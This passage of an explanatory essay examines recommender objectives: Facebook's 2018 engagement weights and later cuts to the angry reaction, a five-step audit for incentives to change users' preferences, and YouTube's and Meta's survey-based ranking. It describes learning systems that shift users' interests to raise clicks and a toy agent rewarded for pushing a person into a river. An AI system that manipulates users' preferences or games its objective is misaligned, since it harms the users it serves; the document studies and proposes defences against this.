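In a November 2018 memo, Facebook's researchers reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that 13 other popular publishers and websites showed a similar pattern. This correlation does not show that negative comments caused the clicks, since an upsetting news event can produce both. The researchers also predicted that some publishers would exploit the pattern "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

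Political parties described the same pressure. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their attacks. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, not a count of posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an analysis by Constella Intelligence, a security firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 per cent over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking. A better test would have compared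 the same parties' posts on Facebook and Twitter before and after January 2018.

Still, a publisher and political parties in several countries reported the response that the weights would encourage. The change therefore probably made some creators more negative, though nobody has shown by how much.

### Fixes that had to protect the metric

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. They concluded that the weight given to reshares was amplifying angry voices. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting the spread of posts to people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author.

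Others focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

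That condition made an effective fix hard to approve. A change that stops rewarding arguments in the comments should reduce the number of comments, which would count as a loss on the metric. Tests on users would also miss much of the benefit, because publishers would not yet have had a reason to make their posts less provocative.

Demotions, which lower the scores of posts that a classifier flags as harmful, could also fail because scores had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (*Washington Post*) that a data scientist discovered this in 2019. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. A demotion might halve a post's score, but half a billion was still enough to put it at the top of the feed. Large weights helped to produce such scores. The weight for live video could reach 600, and Facebook capped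 it at 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

Clicking the angry face is an ambiguous signal. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face instead, but clicking it made Facebook show more posts of that kind. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

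In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In July 2019 staff began to circulate a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions further, perhaps to zero. Some employees objected to ranking emotions, and one pointed out that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" when managers decided against a worldwide change.

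In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the ranking weight of all reactions to 1.5. That September it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" to 2. According to Metz, staff had also considered 0.5 for the angry reaction and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

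An invented example shows how much these cuts could change a feed. A friend's wedding photo gets 80 likes, 20 love reactions and 2 significant comments for every thousand people who see it. A hostile article about a politician gets 30 likes, 40 angry reactions and 2 significant comments. The last column gives the article's score if it starts an argument and gets 6 significant comments instead. The example keeps a significant comment at 30 points throughout, although Facebook also changed other parts of the formula.

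| Period | Angry | Love | Wedding photo | Hostile article | Article with an argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 240 | 290 | 410 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 220 | 250 | 370 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 170 | 150 | 270 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 180 | 90 | 210 |

At launch, the photo scores 80 + 20 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 240, and the article scores 30 + 40 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 290. The photo moves ahead once the weight of a reaction drops to 1.5. But the article with an argument outscores the photo in every period, because its four extra comments add 120 points. A publisher that lost reach when the angry reaction stopped counting could recover it by provoking more comments.

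The discount for strangers could prevent this. If only strangers reacted to the article or commented on it, its score at launch would be 0.3 × 410 = 123, well below the photo's. Reshares weaken that protection, because the people arguing under a reshared article may be friends of whoever shared it.

After the September change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off between reducing this content and keeping users active.

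Angry reactions were relatively rare, which helps to explain that result. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at the launch weights, angry reactions would have contributed less than 2 per cent of the points from these three. Removing those points could sharply lower the scores of the few posts that depended on them while barely affecting the rest of the feed.

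The change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement. The same overhaul also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and were a common way to game the feed.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook told Metz that the 2018 metric was not a "sea change", because its ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. Mosseri's announcement supports this, since it described reactions, comments and shares as signals already in use. But the weights on those signals determine which posts rank highest, so changing them can give publishers a new reason to start arguments even if the signals stay the same.

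The company also said that a significant amount of internal and external research had led to the metric, and that it ran three tests at different strengths before the launch. The survey of 69,000 people and the experiments with extra likes and comments confirm that there was research. But the tests covered only a subset of users, and they could show how people responded to the posts that existed in late 2017, but not what Polish parties would post in 2019.

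Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it does not address the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded parties for attacking each other.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied on Facebook's behalf that the company ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good, but did not discuss the weights. The documents partly support both sides. Facebook reduced downstream MSI for political and health posts and stopped rewarding angry reactions, but the second change came almost three years after an employee first raised the problem.

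In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Meta still lists the chance that a post will start a conversation among the predictions it uses to rank Facebook's feed, now alongside predictions based on surveys.

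## Auditing an objective before launch

Before launch, a designer can look for side effects like those of Facebook's 2018 formula by listing the ways a system could raise its objective and asking which of them users would accept. Researchers have developed tools for parts of this work, which a designer can combine into a five-step audit: write down the objective, diagram what the feed affects, mark the acceptable routes to a higher score, test the learning method, and estimate how far users' preferences would move.

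Suppose a news app shows each user one post a day, and its objective is total clicks over the next 30 days. As in the earlier example, the probability of a click is always 0.30 for calm posts. For outrage posts, it starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.02 with each one shown, up to a maximum of 0.60.

### Writing down what selects for clicks

The app's ranking model predicts only the next click, but the company also chooses the weights in the ranking formula. Each month it tries several settings on separate groups of users and keeps the one that gets the most clicks in 30 days. The audit has to cover the model, the choice of weights and any launch tests, and note the time horizon of each.

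Suppose one setting fills the feed with calm posts, while another, which gives more weight to comments, fills it with outraged ones. The table shows the expected clicks per user.

| Length of test | Calm setting | Outrage setting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 14 days | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 30 days | 9.0 | 13.8 |

The outrage setting wins the monthly test, though the calm setting would win a one-week test. This happens even though no model in the app optimises for anything beyond the next click. Longer tests usually measure a change's effects more accurately, but a setting can also score higher in them by changing the user.

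The audit should also record which users' clicks the metric includes. As described earlier, an average over active users can rise when people leave. Total clicks avoid this problem.

### Drawing what the feed affects

The next step is to draw a causal influence diagram, like the one in the definition of user tampering, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, in a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control X is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the objective.

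The news app makes one decision a month, which is the choice of setting. (A system that decides afresh for every post makes many decisions, but a designer can treat the choice of its whole policy as one.) Two of the app's paths are

setting → posts → clicks on those posts → total clicks

setting → posts → interests → later clicks → total clicks

Users' interests lie on the second path, so the app may have an incentive to change them. The interests people had before they joined also affect clicks, but no path runs through them because the setting cannot change them. If the objective counted only the click on the first post, the second path would disappear.

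The formal definition of this incentive compares the best-scoring setting with a hypothetical case in which X takes the value it would have had under a different setting, while all other effects stay the same. If the expected objective differs between the two, there is an incentive to control X. In the app, the outrage setting scores best, with 13.8 clicks. If users saw the same outrage posts but kept the interests they would have had under the calm setting, they would click on 30 × 0.20 = 6 of them. The effect on interests therefore adds 7.8 clicks, more than half of the total.

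A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the chance of a click on an outrage post could never rise above 0.28, the calm setting would score best. Users on that setting never see outrage posts, so a change in their taste for outrage would not alter the total. The path would still be in the diagram, but there would be no incentive. The absence of a path is more informative because it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

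### Marking the acceptable routes

A designer can then decide, for each path, whether the system may use it. The marks in this table are one possible set of decisions.

| Route from posts to total clicks | Example | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the posts themselves | The user finds a story interesting | Acceptable |
| Satisfaction, then return visits | Good stories bring the user back | Acceptable |
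| New data, then a better model | A test post reveals an interest in sailing | Acceptable |
| Habit, then return visits | The user checks the app compulsively | Off limits |
| Changed interests | Outrage becomes more clickable | Off limits |
| Changed behaviour by creators | Newspapers write angrier stories | Off limits |

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a test for what a system should not try to influence. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate influence could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to specify which ones its feed should encourage. In their model of a news service, they treat users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they consider it fair to win loyalty through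 good service.

Loyalty is harder to audit than that suggests, because the cases in the second and fourth rows of the table look identical in the logs, as they do with Kuaishou's system for shortening the time between visits. The time-limit tool from the digital addiction experiment could help a company tell them apart.

Putting all changes in users' interests off limits also has a drawback, because the system would get no credit for introducing someone to chess. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to protect as an ethical decision, and the designer can't derive it from a diagram.

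### Testing the learning method

The next question is whether the learning method hides or reveals an incentive, in the sense defined earlier. This is hard to tell from a large recommender, which might fail to act on an incentive only because it lacks data or training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", problems so small that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals. In both, the learner can accept a worse result now to make its next task easier. A learner whose objective counts only the current result passes if it never makes this trade.

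In the prediction test, the learner has no inputs and repeatedly guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both have an average of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state is 1, and zero when the state is 0. The penalty is the squared error, so the best guess in any one round is zero for both. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, the state in the next round is 0, so y₁ is certain to be zero in that round.

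If σ² is 1, guessing zero every time gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the error on y₂ but removes the error on y₁, for a total of about 1.25. The learner fails if it discovers this strategy.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
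|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by a full point in the next. A learner with γ = 0 values only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, even though this averages −1/2 per round and always cooperating averages 0. Cooperation counts as the failure here because it gives up immediate reward to improve the learner's later position, as the app's outrage setting does.

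Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which works much like the app's monthly choice of settings. This method trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

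Surprisingly, learners failed even when replacement happened after every round and depended only on that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner's current action is evidence of its previous one. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated before, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. A learner that switches to defecting gains half a point once and then gets −1/2 a round, less than steady cooperators get, so it tends to be replaced.

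The same thing could happen in the news app if the company compared settings only by their clicks on day 30. By then, users of the outrage setting would click with probability 0.60 and users of the calm setting with probability 0.30, so the company would still be selecting for changed interests, even though it would appear to be using a one-day horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the user tampering simulation, with γ = 0 and no outer layer. It failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The method keeps an average reward for each action but has no record of the previous round. Since it usually repeats its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. The average reward for cooperation can therefore be at least as high as the average for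 defection.

This result is more fragile than the one for population-based training. Across 30 runs, including those five, only 10 failed. The failures also depended on starting the learner as if it had just cooperated and giving it one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2. Without that start, it always learned to defect. Still, the tests show that setting γ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

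To check whether the tests predict behaviour in a more realistic setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers become more interested in whatever topic the service puts at the top, and they return more often if they like that topic. Population-based training made readers' interests drift earlier and faster, but only among systems that predicted readers' choices with more than about 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, it caused less drift than ordinary training.

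A company that tested only a weak prototype could miss the problem. The news app's designers should run the unit tests on their full process, including the monthly choice of settings, and repeat any simulation with a model as accurate as the one they plan to launch. They could skip the unit tests if they trained a model directly on the 30-day total, since such a model is supposed to give up clicks now for more clicks later.

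### Estimating how far preferences would move

None of these steps measures how much a particular recommender would change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating this from past logs before launch.

Their user model takes the record of what someone saw and chose, and estimates that person's current preferences. Logs contain no true preferences to check the estimate against, so training checks it through choices. A formula called a choice model turns the estimated preferences into a probability for each item on offer:

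probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the feed) × e^(β u·x)

Here u stands for the user's preferences and x for an item's features. Their product, u·x, measures how well they match. The number β sets how consistently people choose the best match. Training adjusts the user model until the items people chose get high probabilities.

The researchers can then forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender produces a feed, the user model simulates a choice from it, and both are added to the user's record as if they had happened. Repeating these steps produces one possible future for the user, and the forecast is the average of many such futures.

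The forecast also needs a standard for judging which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good preferences. They name a few "safe shifts" and treat any large departure from them as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would happen if the user saw a random feed, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. If uₜ is the user's preferences at step t under the new recommender, uₜ* the preferences under the safe shift, and xₜ the item the user picks, the distance between the two is

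D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ*]

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all the steps. This is how much better the chosen items match the user's new preferences than the preferences they would otherwise have had. In the news app, with clicks as the measure and starting interests as the safe shift, D is 13.8 − 6.0 = 7.8 for the outrage setting and zero for the calm one.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences are directions on a circle. The match between a user and an item is the cosine of the angle between them. Users started near 130 degrees, but users near 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. If it shifts someone's preferences from 130 to 270 degrees and then shows them an item at 270, the match is 1. Under their starting preferences it would have been −0.77, so that item adds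 1.77 to D.

The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. The last two columns score the same choices by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
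| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and shifted users' preferences the most, until they chose items they would not have wanted before. The short-horizon recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Training the long-horizon recommender to score well on all three measures kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

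Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies would approve a launch that reduced engagement that much. The gains in the other columns are also less impressive than they look, because the penalised system was rewarded in training for exactly those scores. They show that a system can optimise the penalty, but not whether real users would be better off.

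Those results also relied on knowing the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used the learned user model instead, the audit still rated both penalised long-horizon systems above both unpenalised ones, but it understated the harm. For an unpenalised system trained on the learned model, the three scores added up to 3.4 by the users' true preferences, while the model's estimate was 7.2. A company could use such estimates to compare two recommenders, but it should not rely on them to decide whether either is safe.

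The method also depends on assuming the right choice model. Suppose a user faces two items, equally common in the feed, and picks the better match 88 per cent of the time. The formula gives this result if the difference in match is 1 and β is 2, and also if the difference is 0.5 and β is 4. If the user later becomes more consistent, the company cannot tell from the log whether their preferences have grown stronger or they have only become more decisive. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong choice model did little damage, and that worse ones also predicted choices less well. A company could therefore notice a bad model from its poor predictions, but it could not use predictions to decide between two explanations that predict the same choices.

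The simulation was favourable in other ways too. Half of the training data came from feeds that were random most of the time, which helped the model forecast the effects of a random feed. Real logs contain few random items. The simulated users also had to choose something from every feed, whereas real users can close the app.

### Removing an incentive

If the audit finds an incentive that is off limits, the company can change what it maximises. The table shows how the news app's two settings would score under different rules. The penalty is a multiple of D, which is measured from users' starting interests.

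| What the company maximises | Calm setting | Outrage setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks over 30 days | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Clicks on the first day only | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 30-day clicks with interests held at their starting level | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 30-day clicks minus 0.5 × D | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 30-day clicks minus 0.8 × D | 9.0 | 7.6 |

Counting only the first day removes the incentive, but also the credit for satisfying users and learning about them. The other methods are meant to keep some of that credit.

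**Context swapping**, proposed by Krueger and colleagues, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives something up to change its surroundings, the next learner gets the benefit. With swapping, Q-learning passed in every run. Failures in both unit tests fell nearly to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and replacement after every round, up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative.

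Swapping systems between copies of the simulated audience had no clear effect on drift in the news simulation under population-based training. The researchers think this is because the copies grew apart, so what a system learned in one no longer suited the next. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, swapping at first reduced drift by slowing down learning. Later it made the systems more accurate, and preferences drifted further than before.

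The news app shows another weakness. Suppose 30 settings rotate daily through 30 groups of users. If only one setting shows outrage, it is always shown to users whose interests have not changed, so it gets 6 clicks in 30 days, against 9 for a calm setting. But each additional outrage setting leaves users a little more responsive, which adds an average of 0.3 clicks to an outrage setting's total. Once there are more than ten others, an outrage setting gets more clicks than a calm one. The prisoner's dilemma does not have this problem, because defecting earns an extra half-point whatever the previous learner did.

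**Path-specific objectives** count a decision's effects only along acceptable paths. Everitt and colleagues suggest a simple version that rewards a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model predicts the clicks from the user's original preferences. This model must not learn the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how users respond to each post when they see it in isolation. The third row of the table applies this idea.

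When Farquhar and colleagues score an action, they replace the delicate variable, such as a user's preferences, with the value it would have had under some default behaviour. They suggest estimating that value by simulating a trusted recommender, applying a rule for how preferences usually change, or keeping preferences as they are now.

In one published illustration of a path-specific objective, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. Under a path-specific objective that protects the person's position, pushing earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Likewise, a recommender with such an objective would respond if a user became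 interested in chess for other reasons, but would get no credit for causing that interest itself.

In the news simulation, all three versions reduced the drift in readers' preferences but did not stop it. There was no meaningful loss of accuracy, and readers' loyalty changed as much as before. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation makes readers more interested in anything they see. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that influencing it without an incentive to do so rarely does harm.

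Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many sides. But policy views changed in the seven-week experiment on X described earlier, which is some evidence against this.

Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify the effect these objectives require, even with unlimited data, unless the designer makes further assumptions. In the app, the company would need to know how many outrage posts a person would click on after a month of seeing them if that month had not changed their interests. No group of users is in that position, so the company would have to estimate the number with a model.

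**Penalties on preference shift** discourage change from any cause, including accidental changes that path-specific objectives ignore. They weaken the incentive to change preferences but may not remove it. In the table, the outrage setting scores higher than the calm setting until the penalty reaches about 0.62. With a penalty of 1, the company maximises the clicks that users would have made with their original interests, which in this example is the same as the path-specific objective.

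A large penalty creates a different problem, because it rewards the system for keeping people's preferences as they are. A system with no incentive to change preferences can leave people to change their own minds. Carroll and colleagues also want to avoid freezing preferences, so they combine two safe shifts with ordinary engagement. Of these methods, a path-specific objective fits best where people's preferences often change for good reasons, and a penalty fits best where accidental changes are the main worry.

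### What the audit cannot find

An audit of incentives does not check whether the objective is a good measure of value. A feed full of clickbait could pass every step, because clickbait increases clicks through the direct path from posts to clicks, which the designer has marked as acceptable.

Side effects can also go unnoticed. Suppose the outrage setting makes users sleep less, and tired people click as often as rested ones. No path runs from the setting through sleep to total clicks, so there is no incentive to reduce sleep, even though users lose it. Everitt and colleagues state that their criterion does not detect such effects. The criterion also does not measure how strong an incentive is.

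The diagram includes only the causes people thought of. If a Facebook team had drawn one in 2017 without an arrow from the ranking formula to what political parties write, it would have found no incentive there. The relationships in the diagram can also change after launch, for example when publishers work out what the formula rewards. A long holdout can show whether users changed as the audit predicted, but it would miss changes by creators that reach both groups.

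### Auditing real recommenders

Krueger, Farquhar and Carroll, each with colleagues, tested their methods on simulated users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how often recommenders cause undesirable changes in preferences in practice. Some related audits use data from real people, but they address different questions.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe for such audits. The auditor chooses something to change, an outcome to watch and a number that summarises the outcome. One of its measures, reachability, is how high a user can make their probability of seeing a particular item by changing their own ratings over a given number of steps. Another, stability, concerns how much one user's recommendations can change when another user changes their own ratings.

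Reachability would show whether the news app's users could get out of an outrage feed. Suppose the app ranks posts by each user's observed click rate, which is 0.30 for calm posts, and a user has clicked on 8 of 20 outrage posts, a rate of 0.40. If the user ignores the next seven outrage posts, that rate falls to 8 in 27, just under 0.30, and calm posts return. In these terms, the European Commission's complaint that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while is about low reachability.

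Sharma and colleagues tested their measures on a million film ratings from MovieLens. A matrix factorisation system, an older kind of recommender that describes each user and film with a short list of numbers, gave users more control over their own recommendations than a neural network did. It also gave other users more influence over those recommendations. An auditor can estimate both measures without seeing inside the system by changing the inputs slightly and observing the outputs, though this method found smaller gains in reachability than full access did. The auditor still needs permission to run the tests, and the study did not involve a live platform.

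*When Category Means Move* (2026) uses production logs to compare the average engagement of each video category in ordinary recommendations with the average for matched videos that the platform inserted at random. The average in ordinary recommendations can change even if a category's appeal has not, because the recommender decides who sees those videos.

The paper audits only measurements, but random insertions would also help with the last step of an incentive audit. If the news app's logs showed the click rate on outrage posts rising from 0.20 to 0.60, the app might have changed its users' interests, or it might have become better at finding people who already liked outrage. To find out which, the company could insert a few outrage posts at random for users of both settings. If interests had changed, users of the outrage setting would click on these posts more often than users of the other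 setting. A rise from 0.20 to 0.60 would be obvious with a few dozen users in each group, but detecting a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 would take about 26,000 in each.

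## Replacing clicks with surveys and return visits

A feed full of clickbait can pass an audit of incentives because the audit does not assess the objective itself. Most platforms that no longer trust clicks have turned to ranking by viewing time, survey answers or return visits. YouTube has changed its objective twice and publicly explained why.

### From views to star ratings

Until 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to produce views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post from September of that year, YouTube said that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if viewers then abandoned them. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a longer account from 2021, gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on one promising thumbnail after another and each time find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, but the system counted every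 click as a success.

The new objective was the time a suggestion added to the whole viewing session, including any videos watched afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, while viewing time rose. The change would have failed a launch test based on clicks. Cunningham and colleagues say the change also raised long-term retention, but the 2021 account they cite gives no figure for that.

In a 2012 post, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. The two-selves model gives a reason to doubt this, because sessions also get longer when content becomes more moreish. By 2021, YouTube acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal". Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the recommender, described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

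YouTube's remedy was "valued watchtime". The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five. The table applies the three objectives to four invented videos, each shown 100 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Minutes watched | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 12 | 1 |
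| Compilation of clips | 8 | 15 | 0.2 | 120 | 24 |
| Cookery lesson | 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Flat-Earth film, shown to believers | 6 | 12 | 0.9 | 72 | 65 |

A different video ranks first under each objective. The misleading thumbnail gets the most clicks, the compilation gets the most viewing time, and the flat-Earth film gets the most valued time. YouTube itself uses the flat-Earth example to explain why it cannot rely on satisfaction alone. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate or harmful, classifiers extend their judgements to the whole site, and YouTube demotes anything classed as "borderline", however much its viewers like it. Under that rule, the cookery lesson would rank first. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, and that year American viewing of them through recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to fell by 70 per cent.

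Valued watchtime still adds up minutes, so a twenty-minute cooking lesson scores twice as much as a ten-minute lesson on the same recipe if viewers watch both to the end and rate them equally. A rating also covers only one video. If someone watches a dozen four-star videos until two in the morning, each view counts as a success, even if they regret the evening. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make a similar objection to training chatbots on users' immediate ratings.

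YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender's two goals, along with helping people find videos they want to watch. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that the company still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true without knowing how much weight the recommender gives to predicted survey responses. Moehring and colleagues reviewed platforms' disclosures in 2025 and found that no platform gave the relative weights of its predictions. Only TikTok and Snap said which signals counted most, and both named engagement.

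### Scoring every video from a few answers

Platforms can ask people about only a tiny fraction of the videos they see, so they train a model to predict the missing answers. Meta does this for Facebook Reels. It picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", collecting thousands of ratings from 1 to 5 each day. Meta's main ranking model already predicts likes, shares and other actions for every video. A second, much smaller model takes those predictions as inputs and learns which combinations go with high ratings. It can then estimate how any user would rate any video.

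Suppose the small model has learned this rule, in which each P is a prediction from the main model:

log-odds of a good answer = −0.5 + 2 × P(watches to the end) + 5 × P(likes) − 8 × P(taps "not interested")

One video has probabilities of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.10, which give log-odds of 0 and a 50 per cent chance of a good survey answer. Another has probabilities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01, which give log-odds of 0.72 and a 67 per cent chance. People are more likely to finish the first video, but the second now has the higher survey score.

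Survey answers help because their errors differ from those of engagement signals. But the model can correct only errors that show up in its inputs. If its only inputs are predicted actions, two videos with the same predictions get the same survey score, even if one leaves people annoyed. Meta therefore also gives the model information about the content.

These models are not very accurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful when there are many videos to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a normal curve, users would rate the video with the highest prediction out of 1,000 about 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the video a perfect model would pick.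 Several platforms also said that the same model worked better for some subjects than others, so a model that does well on average could still make poor predictions about politics.

The answer scale affects survey results, as do biases in who answers and how. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, which may be why YouTube once offered choices running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

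Some systems use surveys only to check their rankings. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a short-video ranker that still learns from clicks and viewing time, but also estimates the uncertainty of each satisfaction score. Its rankings agreed better with questionnaire answers than the rankings of the two systems it built on.

### What the survey model changed on Facebook Reels

Before it had the survey model, Meta used hand-written rules to infer people's interests from their behaviour. When it compared the two with survey answers, it found these results:

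| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Both columns imply that about 39 per cent of the videos matched the viewer's interests, so picking videos at random would have given a precision of about 39 per cent, only nine points below Meta's old rules. A rule that never predicted a match would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model improved on them, but more than a third of the matches it predicted were wrong.

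Meta then modestly boosted videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta also reports better retention, though it gives no figure, and says people saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular.

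The ratings are the least surprising of these results, because Meta had trained the model to raise them. Asking people a different question, such as whether they were glad of the time they had spent, would have been a more independent test. The rise in engagement suggests that the old system failed to find videos that people both liked and watched. It also made the launch an easy decision, so the test does not show what Meta would do with a change that raised ratings but lowered engagement.

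### Asking people whether they will return

Another group at Meta looked for a survey question that would predict whether people come back. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people straight after a video how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they asked other users how well a video matched their interests (58,872 answers) or whether it had been worth their time (76,263). The questions appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

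The researchers then predicted who would return the next day, which they defined as watching more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model used each person's previous 28 days of activity, what they had done that day, and details of the video and the user. They added the survey answers to this model one question at a time.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
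|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Baseline and likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseline and worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Baseline and match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. But it had an advantage, because answering it meant predicting what the researchers measured. Someone who opens the app every day out of habit can truthfully say that they are likely to return. The baseline already accounts for past activity, but people also know things that their past activity does not show, such as whether they are about to go on holiday.

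To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers, leaving out the neutral ones. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, the adjustment was

- a fixed boost if p was above 0.76
- no change if p was between 0.38 and 0.76
- a demotion proportional to 0.38 − p if p was lower.

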